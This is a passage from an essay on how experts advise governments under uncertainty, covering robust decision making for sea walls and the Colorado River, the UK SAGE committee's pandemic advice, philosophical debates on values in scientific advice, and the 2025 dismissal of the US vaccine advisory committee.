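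Supporters of these methods accept much of this. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author agreed that the choice of scenarios could be arbitrary, but said there were methods for finding the relevant ones. Analysts can also publish their list of futures and invite opponents to add to it. Robalino and Lempert went further and had a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none. This is a good safeguard, although the computer could search only the futures that their model could produce.

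Probabilities also re-enter the analysis, usually without anyone stating them. If the town builds the raisable wall to save money on average, it is acting as if the chance of a high sea level is at least 4%. If analysts simulate 1,000 futures, 400 of them with a high sea level, and recommend the plan that succeeds most often, they have in effect given the high sea level a 40% chance. The university lecture notes *Deep Uncertainty* (CEVE 421/521) make the same point, that the range of scenarios acts as a probability distribution.

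The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had a related worry in the early 2000s. He argued that if experts refused to say how likely emissions scenarios were, policy makers would make up their own probabilities, and probably worse ones. He was right that somebody will always guess, and a council that reports only the smallest regret hides the guess. But if the council publishes its 4% and 10% thresholds, everyone can see what they would need to believe to prefer each wall, and can argue about that openly.

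Regret is also odd in that it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone suggests moving the seafront inland for £60 million, and the national government promises to refund £40 million if the sea level turns out to be high. This option would cost £20 million if the sea level is high and £60 million otherwise.

| | Regret if sea level is low, middle, high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
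| Low wall | 0, 0, 80 | 80 |
| High wall | 30, 10, 25 | 30 |
| Raisable wall | 5, 2, 35 | 35 |
| Move inland | 50, 30, 0 | 50 |

Adding the option of moving to the list switches the town's choice from the raisable wall to the high one, even though the town would not choose to move and neither wall's cost has changed. Zachary calls this kind of result "somewhat illogical" and warns against using the method uncritically.

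An obvious check is to try another rule. If the town wants a wall that never costs more than £60 million, the high wall and the raisable wall both pass, regardless of which other options are considered. But different rules can give different answers. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies for cutting emissions by their largest regret and by their average regret. Both rules favour strict policies and give similar results until 2050. After that they differ on when the world should start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Rules that don't use regret might change the ranking more. It is fairly reassuring if several reasonable rules favour the same policy, and advisers should tell the minister if they don't.

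### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. Its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have fallen to historic lows since a drought began in 2000. The river's future flow depends on the climate, and scientists' projections vary widely.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, was an early user of robust decision making. For a study of supply and demand published in 2012, analysts worked out which actions would be best in each of many futures, then looked for actions worth taking in most of those futures. A plan could start with these actions and add others if the river got drier. Napa Watersheds' *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* (2021) describes a later guide to such methods for the agency's planners.

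The rules for sharing water when Lake Powell and Lake Mead are low date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) says they were "not robust enough". The agency set out to find new rules that would work under a wide range of conditions, and it put a tool online that let anyone design a strategy for running the reservoirs.

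The Bureau of Reclamation had wanted rules that would last about 20 years, but after four years of talks the seven states had still not agreed. According to its *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the government instead adopted a ten-year framework of key thresholds and ranges, with detailed guidelines for only the first two years. The plan is adaptive, but the government adopted it partly because the states could not agree on anything longer.

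This result is disappointing, because Lempert's approach is supposed to help people agree on decisions even when they disagree about the future. But the method may not be to blame. Simulations can show how much water a plan would save, but not which state should give it up. The Bureau of Reclamation also warns that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs, so there may be no robust policy for those futures.

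### Does it lead to better decisions?

Nobody has shown that governments make better decisions with these methods than without them. Researchers have tested some of the charts and procedures in laboratory and field experiments, but Lempert himself has written that robust decision making needs much more evaluation. The Colorado River case isn't a proper test, because nobody knows what the states would have done without the simulations.

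Calculations can at least show when caution pays. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) examines when a manager should replace the engines in a fleet of buses without knowing exactly how far the buses will travel. The ordinary rule treats the estimated probabilities as if they were correct. The robust rule considers a set of probabilities around the estimate and prepares for the worst of them. (This is a different method from Lempert's, but it has the same purpose.)

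Whether the robust rule or the ordinary rule did better depended on which probabilities were true. Caution improved the worst result only up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 (trusting the estimate completely) to 1. A manager who prepared for every conceivable error did worse, even in the worst case, than one who prepared for a moderate error.

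## How a committee's advice reaches ministers: the UK in the pandemic

Early in 2020, British ministers had to respond to a new virus without knowing how fast it was spreading, how many people it would kill or how long the public would put up with restrictions. They relied mainly on one committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for scientific advice. A public inquiry has since collected the committee's papers and questioned the people involved, so outsiders can follow the advice from request to decision in unusual detail. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, published the findings in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* in November 2025.

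### How SAGE works

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. In an emergency, the government's chief scientific adviser invites whichever experts seem relevant. Patrick Vallance held that post during the pandemic and chaired the meetings with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. SAGE ran for longer than it ever had before, meeting 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, or about once a week. More than 350 scientists contributed.

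In outline, the advice went through five stages:

1. Officials sent SAGE a question.
2. A group of specialists studied it. One group compared models of the epidemic from several universities, and another advised on how people would behave.
3. SAGE discussed the answer, and its staff wrote up the agreed view as minutes.
4. Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister and other ministers.
5. Ministers decided, taking account of the economy, politics and practical limits as well.

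### Choosing the scientists

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of experts with SAGE's staff, and included people who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance told the Inquiry of a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behaviour group, said that nobody had time for a proper search and that only people who could get away from their jobs and families could contribute much. Most of them were unpaid.

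Morgan tries to avoid this problem by looking for experts from every major school of thought. Whitty warned that including every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for argument. He has a point, but a small group can still be varied, and SAGE had large gaps. Two committees of MPs concluded in the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021) that until May 2020 SAGE either had too few people who knew about social care or gave the subject too little weight. Meanwhile, hospitals were discharging patients into care homes without adequate testing.

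Some gaps were due to simple confusion. The Welsh invitation to the first meeting went to a chief scientific adviser whose job did not cover health. He didn't attend, and nobody from the Welsh Government attended a meeting until 11 February.

### Asking the questions

Vallance said the government often asked questions that were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. The behaviour group, by contrast, complained that some early requests were vague. Scientists often had to clarify a question before they could start answering it. Departments also went straight to the specialist groups, sometimes with impossible deadlines. Whitty thinks senior scientists and officials should have sorted all the requests in one place from early on.

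A more serious problem was that the scientists didn't always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdown in detail in early March 2020. He said it was not clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The MPs found that the government widely assumed the public would not accept a long lockdown. The scientists and the ministers may each have been cautious because the other was. Solution scanning, which lists every option before anyone judges them, is meant to prevent this.

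Ministers ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that they should have done so a week earlier, and cites a modelling estimate that this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The modellers' hesitation was one of several causes of the delay.

Advisers disagree about whether they should wait to be asked. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first investigation, into pandemic preparations, Whitty said that expert committees should spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on questions nobody has asked. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of a committee on respiratory viruses, said that such committees should keep to their brief. The Inquiry agreed with Whitty in its *Module 1 report* (2024). Events in March 2020 also support him, because a committee that keeps strictly to its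 brief can't tell ministers that the brief leaves something out.

Requests for advice improved from the summer of 2020, when officials began to sort and track them. In early 2021 the government asked SAGE for advice on a safe way out of lockdown. The Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's staff, told the Inquiry that this request was a good example of how advice should work. The scientists understood what ministers wanted and had much better data than a year earlier. They knew it would take about five weeks to see how each step had affected infections. The result was a plan that could be adjusted after each step.

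### One agreed view

SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed position, known as a consensus statement. This practice came from Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response, which recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, explained how the modellers reached agreement on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If one team's estimate was unusual, the others asked why, since the team might have used different data or assumptions. If the estimate survived the questioning, the group reflected it in the uncertainty it reported. Medley thought reaching consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

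Van-Tam gave the best argument for a single view. He said that if Vallance and Whitty had given the prime minister several conflicting opinions, the prime minister would have asked which one to listen to, and one person's opinion would then have decided the matter. Speed was another reason, because the two men often went straight from SAGE into a meeting with ministers. Whitty said that consensus did not mean pretending that everyone agreed, and that SAGE gave a central view and, where necessary, described the spread of opinion around it.

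Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Whitty agreed that they should have stated the level of confidence from the beginning. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, said that presenting ministers with a single view gives them too few options and steers them towards a particular policy.

Suppose seven out of ten modellers think infections double every six days, and the other three think they double every three days. If 10,000 people are infected now, the majority expects 40,000 infections in 12 days and the minority expects 160,000. A minister who hears only the majority view might wait a week for better data, without knowing that three of the modellers would consider this reckless.

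Some minutes were more helpful. In September 2020, for example, SAGE had "high confidence" that hospital admissions were rising, but only "moderate confidence" that the epidemic was growing faster than its latest estimates showed. A minister could see from this which claim was firmer, but not how many of the scientists disagreed or why.

Ministers had other ways to learn about disagreements. Vallance and Whitty tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and officials from several departments sat in on SAGE's meetings. Hallett points out that the briefings helped only those who attended or saw a record of them, and that it is unclear whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes. She still concludes that the consensus approach worked on balance. She wants future minutes to record how confident the group is and what causes the uncertainty, and she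 thinks it would be useful to give ministers a set of options to choose from.

### What happened to the advice

Many ministers found the science hard to follow. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", which the example above depends on.

They also confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast describes what is likely to happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which showed how bad the epidemic could realistically become if the government took no countermeasures. The government used these to help justify a second lockdown. When the epidemic turned out less severe, newspapers and politicians accused the modellers of making false predictions. But the scenarios assumed no countermeasures, so nobody could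 test them once the government had acted.

Ministers had little chance to question the scientists directly, because almost everything went through Vallance and Whitty. This was one reason Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a separate advisory group. At a meeting in September 2020, Johnson did hear from dissenting scientists and from the epidemiologist leading Sweden's response.

The scientists rarely found out what had happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behaviour group with Yardley, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". This protected them from political pressure, but it also kept them from learning which advice had been useful or whether ministers had understood it.

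Outsiders couldn't check the advice either. In the month from 17 March 2020, ministers said they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of their 30 press conferences. But SAGE did not publish the minutes of its meetings until 29 May. Vallance, who started the process that led to their publication, now thinks they should have been public from the start.

### The missing economic advice

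SAGE did not advise on the economy, and the government set up no equivalent body to do so. The government relied on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy and never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or of not having one. In September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, the Treasury called the idea "catastrophic" in a paper advising the chancellor to oppose it. The paper did not analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising without a lockdown. The following month Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis."

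Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns for reliable predictions, including how people would behave. She may have been right, but expert elicitation is useful in this kind of situation. The Treasury could have asked a group of economists how much people would cut their spending with and without a lockdown, and given ministers the ranges. The ranges might have been very wide, but ministers would have had to compare two costs instead of looking at only one. Officials discussed creating an economic version of SAGE in June 2020, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. The Treasury has since conceded that it should have consulted more outside experts.

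### Three verdicts

The MPs' report of October 2021 criticised the advice most harshly. It concluded that Britain had made a "serious early error" by trying to manage the spread of the virus rather than stop it, as many East Asian countries did. Ministers and their scientific advisers had agreed on this approach, which the MPs took as a sign of "a degree of groupthink". According to The New Daily (2021), the MPs ranked the early decisions on lockdown, and the advice behind them, among the most important public health failures in the country's history.

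In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also blamed groupthink, but for mistakes made before the pandemic. Officials, experts and ministers had all believed that the country was well prepared and that a plan for influenza would be enough for any pandemic. They had also given little thought to measures such as lockdowns. The Inquiry called this a flaw in the whole system, not just in the expert committees. Two witnesses, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, denied that groupthink had harmed the preparations.

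Hallett was less critical of SAGE in 2025. She found that it had provided "high-quality scientific advice" throughout the pandemic and did not need fundamental change, although it had weaknesses in how it recruited experts, took requests and communicated its advice.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods: the first three months, the years before the pandemic, and the two years of SAGE's work. The advice could have been poor in March 2020 and good a year later, when the scientists had far more data. But the word "throughout" is hard to accept, since the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the same report found scientists, including Vallance, wrong to advise against an early lockdown. Hallett's judgement also rests on documents and testimony, not on accuracy scores like those that Mandel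 and Barnes calculated for intelligence analysts.

The charge of groupthink is hard to prove. The Government Office for Science denies it and says SAGE's scientists constantly asked one another to explain why they were wrong. Experts can also all make the same mistake without any pressure to agree, as the vets did when none of them knew about the infected herd at the market. Britain stopped testing people in the community early in the pandemic, and the MPs themselves said this left it with "virtually no data to analyse". To tell groupthink from shared ignorance, the Inquiry would have needed to know what each scientist thought before the discussion began, but SAGE's minutes do not record this.

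### What a structured procedure could have fixed

Delphi and IDEA both produce such a record, because they start with private answers. A full exercise, which can take weeks, would have been too slow for SAGE. But before each meeting, SAGE's staff could have asked every relevant expert for a best estimate and a range for two or three important numbers, such as the doubling time. They could then have printed the answers, without names, beside the agreed view. Ministers would still have had one main conclusion, but they would also have seen any split like the one between the seven modellers and the three. Writing the questions would also have exposed vague requests sooner.

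This would not have made the estimates right. The American specialists who forecast case numbers in March 2020 gave ranges, and their estimates were still wrong. SAGE would also have needed to recruit people with different views, because the procedure could only reveal disagreements among those who took part.

Other failures lay with ministers. In July 2020 the government announced "Eat Out to Help Out", which subsidised restaurant meals, without telling SAGE or asking how the scheme might affect infections. In October it designed a three-tier system of local restrictions, again without asking SAGE. Vallance and Whitty saw the plan shortly before it took effect, and Vallance warned that cases would probably rise. Ministers went ahead, as they were entitled to do. Better advice would not have helped, because they had already received a clear warning.

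Ministers and the modelling group share responsibility for the late work on lockdown. Ministers should have said what they wanted to achieve and what they were willing to consider. But the modelling group chose many of its own projects, so its members could have studied lockdown in detail without waiting for permission.

### The recommendations and the response

Hallett made 19 formal recommendations, five of them about expert advice. One of these five applied only to Northern Ireland and would make its chief medical officer independent of the health department. The UK Government (2026) replied to the other four in March 2026.

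| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Done. Their chief scientific advisers will at least be able to observe. |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls for applications | SAGE has a register and will improve how it selects experts during 2026. Open calls are a "longer-term ambition". |
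| Publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with minutes | SAGE will aim to publish its papers as soon as practicable. The government of the day will judge the risks of publishing advice. |
| Give advisers clear terms, payment for time away from their jobs, and help with wellbeing and security | Some support exists. SAGE will update its terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers. |

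The last recommendation is partly a response to abuse. A newspaper survey in late 2021 found that three-quarters of the government's Covid advisers who responded had suffered significant abuse, sometimes including death threats. Hallett warns that scientists may be less willing to help next time.

The government has also drafted plans for a central taskforce, and it tested parts of them in a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. Hallett wants this taskforce to take charge of requesting advice and bringing it together.

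Several of Hallett's most useful suggestions are not among the 19 formal recommendations. They include stating confidence levels in the minutes, telling scientists how ministers used their advice, training ministers in basic scientific concepts and improving the Treasury's modelling. In its reply, the government addressed only the formal recommendations and said it had passed the other suggestions to its policy teams. It therefore made no public commitment there to most of the changes that would help ministers understand the advice.

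The Inquiry's 2024 report recommended "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for flaws in the government's plans and advice. It also recommended an independent body to oversee preparations for emergencies, which Hallett called its most important proposal. The government chose not to create that body (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

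When the 2025 report came out, the Institute for Government complained that very few lessons had been applied in the five years since the first lockdown. The clearest change to SAGE since then is in who is invited. The government has promised to publish the lessons of its pandemic exercise in winter 2026, and the new terms for advisers are not due until 2027.

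## Facts, values and who should recommend a policy

When British ministers said they were "following the science", they implied that scientists had chosen the policy. Sutherland and Burgman want experts to supply estimates and predictions, and someone else to recommend a policy. Critics say that this proposal rests on a misunderstanding of how governments work, or that experts can't keep values out of their estimates.

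### Why experts might keep to the evidence

Burgman's main reason is that anyone who recommends a policy has to assume the minister shares their goals. Suppose two vets agree that slaughtering every herd near a foot-and-mouth outbreak has a 90% chance of ending it within a month, and that vaccination has a 70% chance. One recommends slaughter because he cares most about reopening export markets. The other recommends vaccination because she doesn't think a quicker end justifies killing thousands of healthy animals. A minister who hears only the recommendations will think the vets disagree about the disease, and may waste time trying to find out which is the better vet.

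According to the University of Cambridge, Sutherland and Burgman also think that advising decision makers directly can make experts less impartial. This is plausible, since a vet who has publicly called for slaughter has a reason to see later figures as proof that it is working.

*In defence of the value free ideal*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), adds a democratic reason: elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Peter Gluckman, writing as a science adviser to the New Zealand government, draws a similar line in *Scientific advice in a troubled world*. Scientists can say whether a policy worked elsewhere, whether it would work here and how large the effect would be. They have no special authority on whether the policy is worth the money, who should bear the risks, or whether the problem is a priority. Gluckman accepts that policy makers in a democracy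 have the right to ignore the evidence, even when this is unwise or dangerous.

Experts can still make recommendations. A doctor who knows that a patient wants to live as long as possible can recommend an operation. The vet can do much the same by stating the goal, as in "If you care most about exports, slaughter the herds." The minister can then use the vet's knowledge and still reject the goal.

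### The reply in *Nature*

Kathryn Oliver, Adam Wellstead and Paul Cairney, who study how governments use evidence, replied to Sutherland and Burgman a few weeks later. In *Policy advice*, they called the pair's view "naive at best, and antidemocratic at worst".

Their main reason was that policymakers respond to much more than evidence, including public opinion, money, unexpected events, the policies and rules they inherit, and the people they trust. Oliver and her colleagues also accused Sutherland and Burgman of repeating negative stereotypes about academics and policymakers, and of overlooking many productive collaborations and people whose jobs combine research and policy. In their view, the pair's rules reduced all this to a straight line from evidence to decision. They added that advice on how to advise should itself be based on evidence.

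The charge of naivety is partly fair. An expert who only provides a well-calibrated estimate may have no effect on the decision. Strict separation can also go wrong, as it did in March 2020, when modellers were slow to study lockdown because they didn't know whether politicians would consider it. But Sutherland and Burgman were mostly writing about how to get better estimates, which are worth having even if ministers sometimes ignore them.

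The charge that their view is antidemocratic is harder to understand, because leaving recommendations to people who answer to voters seems more democratic than leaving them to professors. The charge has some merit against officials who treat public opinion as an error for experts to correct, but Burgman's rule does not require officials to do that.

Cairney and Oliver (2017) argue in *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine* that researchers who want more influence need persuasion as well as better evidence. They may be right, but persuading a minister usually involves appealing to values, which makes Burgman's worry about shared goals more pressing.

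### When is the evidence strong enough?

Some philosophers go further and argue that experts can't even report the facts without making value judgements. The classic version comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has five steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
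3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares a batch of belt buckles that may be defective with a drug that may contain a lethal dose of poison. We should want much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe than before declaring the buckles sound.

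How much stronger the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be the harm from approving a bad batch and C the harm from throwing away a good one. If p is the probability that the batch is bad, approving it has an expected harm of p × H, and throwing it away has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The factory should throw the batch away if p is greater than C/(C + H). If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for buckles, the factory should approve any batch that is more than 50% likely to be good. If approving a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as wasting a good one, the factory needs to be 99.9% sure that the batch is good.

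Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts most of this but rejects the first step. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the scientist who tests it may not know about either. Suppose the batch is 99.5% likely to be safe, the doctor needs 99.99% and the vet needs 99%. If the scientist declares it safe, the doctor may give it to children, but if the scientist declares it unsafe, the vet wastes a usable vaccine. Jeffrey would have the scientist tell both of them that the probability is 99.5% and let each decide.

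This is roughly how expert elicitation works, with experts giving probabilities and the minister making the decision. But Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his position, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also noted that physics textbooks present laws without giving their probabilities.

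### Which rats had cancer?

The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that value judgements enter long before anyone states a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study that regulators used to set limits on dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, then killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other teams looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. The state of Maine weakened its water-quality standards after one of these re-examinations, which was industry-sponsored.

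Suppose one pathologist finds cancer in 10 of 50 rats and another finds it in 20, because they disagree about ten borderline slides. If a regulator halves the permitted dose whenever the cancer rate doubles, those ten slides determine whether factories may release twice as much dioxin. Counting too few cancers may expose people to a poison, while counting too many may close factories for no reason. Douglas thinks a pathologist classifying a borderline slide should consider which mistake would be worse.

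Betz replies that the pathologist doesn't have to choose. Scientists can report that between 10 and 20 rats had cancer. If they don't know whether there is a dose below which dioxin is harmless, they can do the calculation both with and without a safe dose. The regulator then gets four results instead of one, and decides how cautious to be. Betz also cites the IPCC's guidance, under which its authors should give a full range of probabilities only when they know enough. When they know less, they can give a rough size or just a direction, or say that they don't understand the process.

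Douglas has two answers to this kind of proposal. Her practical answer is that researchers can't carry an uncertainty through their calculations if they can't measure it. Those who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Her other answer, which is also Rudner's, is that the range of 10 to 20 may be wrong too, and somebody has to decide that it is good enough.

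Betz thinks scientists can escape this regress by weakening their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. A claim is weak enough when it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Such claims could still be wrong, but policymakers don't worry about that.

But a claim can become useless before it becomes that certain. "Between 0 and 50 rats had cancer" is beyond doubt, but doesn't help the regulator. If a third pathologist finds only four cancers, the scientists must decide whether to extend the range to include this result or leave it out as a mistake. They could describe all three readings, but a report that described every disagreement about every slide would be too long to use.

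Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that practical reasons like these make value judgements unavoidable for advisers. For example, an author who can't tell whether the chance of something is 60% or 70% has to choose between the IPCC's terms "about as likely as not" and "likely", and so between reassuring readers and alarming them.

Scientists can pass most value judgements on to the people who should make them, as Betz argues, but some will remain, as Rudner and Douglas argue. Burgman's division of labour is therefore a good aim, though nobody can achieve it completely. To decide how far to go, scientists can follow the sensible rule in *To hedge or not to hedge* and hedge a claim when it depends on standards that are not widely shared. They would then hedge the count of rat cancers but not the claim that plutonium is toxic.

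The remaining judgements do most harm when nobody mentions them. If the pathologist counts every borderline slide as cancer, to be safe, and the regulator then divides the permitted dose by ten, also to be safe, the public gets two safety margins and knows about only one. Douglas doesn't want this either, and thinks scientists should state their values openly so that others can see why they disagree. She also insists that values may affect only how much evidence a scientist demands, so they can never justify a pathologist ignoring an obvious tumour.

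### The honest broker

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In the case of the town planning a sea wall, a "pure scientist" would publish research on ice sheets and take no interest in the wall. A "science arbiter" would answer the council's factual questions. An "issue advocate" would campaign for a particular wall. An "honest broker" would set out all the reasonable options, including ones the council had not considered, such as moving the seafront inland.

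Pielke thinks the best role for an expert depends on the situation. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so an expert who knows where it is heading can tell people what to do. On abortion, people disagree about values, and no amount of scientific information will settle the matter. An honest broker is most useful in disputes like this, or when the science is very uncertain. Pielke accepts open advocacy, but he objects to experts who claim to be reporting the science while quietly steering people towards the policy they prefer.

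*Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (Doubleday and Wilsdon, 2013) reports similar views from people close to the British government. Geoff Mulgan, one of its contributors, describes a scientific adviser as a broker who needs to be good at translating and combining other people's knowledge. He says putting an eminent scientist into a department may achieve little if the scientist isn't prepared for this role.

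A broker still has a lot of power, because the broker decides which options are reasonable. A list of 40 sea walls would not help the council, and a list of three can steer its decision as much as a recommendation would. This is one reason Pielke thinks a committee with varied views usually makes a better broker than one person. Brokers discuss policies as well as facts, which seems to go beyond what Sutherland and Burgman's rule allows, but the role fits well with solution scanning, which Sutherland and Burgman also recommend.

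### Plural and conditional advice

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex proposed another way to advise governments without deciding for them. He objected to the pressure on experts to give a single, definite answer. His evidence included 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of different ways of generating electricity. Many gave precise results, but the results differed so much that they could have justified almost any ranking of the technologies.

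Stirling wants advice to be plural, which means giving every reasonable interpretation of the evidence, and conditional, which means stating the assumptions and values that each conclusion depends on. Advice about dioxin might look like this, if the lower count of rat cancers implied a 20% chance that the current limit was unsafe and the higher count implied a 60% chance:

| | If the lower count is right (20%) | If the higher count is right (60%) |
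|---|---|---|
| **Missing a danger is nine times as bad as a needless rule** (tighten if the chance is above 10%) | Tighten the limit | Tighten the limit |
| **The two mistakes are equally bad** (tighten if the chance is above 50%) | Keep the limit | Tighten the limit |

A minister who thinks missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm can tighten the limit without waiting for the pathologists to agree. A minister who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs to know which pathologists' count is right. In both cases the experts have given useful advice about what to do without choosing the minister's values.

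The two sides of the philosophical dispute also come closest to agreeing here. Betz allows scientists to say which policy is advisable *given* certain values, because they are not endorsing those values. He points out that Douglas has recommended the same.

The table lets everyone see which assumption the minister relied on and ask why. The minister may still pick whichever answer is convenient, and Jonathan Van-Tam had a related worry about giving the prime minister several opinions instead of SAGE's agreed one. But a minister can ignore a single answer too. The Bank of England already publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, and this hasn't stopped the committee from setting a rate.

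### The vaccine committee

Correct criticism of experts can still help a politician who wants to get rid of them. The clearest example since 2025 has been the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which goes well beyond estimating risks and recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Its recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers have to cover, so it is an obvious target for anyone who wants a different policy.

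In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. Writing in *The Wall Street Journal*, he said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, that it approved almost any vaccine put before it, and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. He also complained that the previous administration's appointments would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. Within days he named eight replacements, some known for criticising vaccines.

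The American Medical Association said that the dismissals would damage trust and upend a transparent process that had saved many lives. The dismissed members said that the country had lost their experience all at once. The charge about conflicts of interest was out of date. Researchers at the University of Southern California later reported in *JAMA* that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from more than 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

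In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, and in January 2026 the government shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association and other groups challenged the changes in court. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the changes to the schedule in March. The judge also put Kennedy's appointments on hold, and the government appealed in May.

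At a hearing on 6 October, a government lawyer said that the committee could not meet because the judge might block any new members too. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the lawyer asked the court to lift the order so that Kennedy could "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work". The appeal judges had doubts about the order, and according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, one could not tell what legal authority it rested on. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted advice to check what the government's disease agency says about vaccines against other sources, which is a poor result for a policy that was supposed to restore trust.

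Other committees were ended too. Gretchen Goldman (2026), in *Attacks on Independent Science and How We're Fighting Back*, counts 194 federal advisory committees that the administration ended in 2025, 151 of them at scientific agencies, compared with 23 in 2024. Goldman runs the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against these cuts. Some of the committees may have outlived their purpose, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold increase in one year.

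### Advocacy at the National Academies

The US National Academies, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government, have faced a different complaint, that they present advocacy as science. In early 2026 the dispute was over a manual that helps judges understand scientific evidence, which the Academies had produced with the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Republican state attorneys general said that the manual's chapter on climate science treated disputed claims as settled, and that its authors were too close to people suing oil companies. Defenders replied that the chapter described well-established science and had been peer reviewed like the rest of the manual. The Center removed the chapter from its version of the manual, but the Academies kept it in theirs.

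The critics' two points need different remedies. If a claim in the chapter is wrong or too confident, someone can show this from the evidence, whoever wrote the chapter. If the authors have an interest in the lawsuits, the manual should disclose it and reviewers with other views should check the text. Neither point requires removing the whole chapter, and removing it leaves judges to learn the science from experts paid by the two sides.

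The dispute also shows that keeping to the facts gives advisers only limited protection. The chapter contained no advice on how judges should rule, but in a lawsuit about who caused the damage, even a true statement about what causes climate change helps one side.

### Accountability or replacement?

Governments need to be able to remove bad advisers. A government that never changed its advisers would be stuck with whatever its predecessors believed. Scientists can also be partly to blame when the public stops trusting them. Occam's Typewriter's *Have We Had Enough of Experts?* (2025) quotes Diane Coyle and Michael Kenny, of the University of Cambridge, who assign scientists part of the blame.

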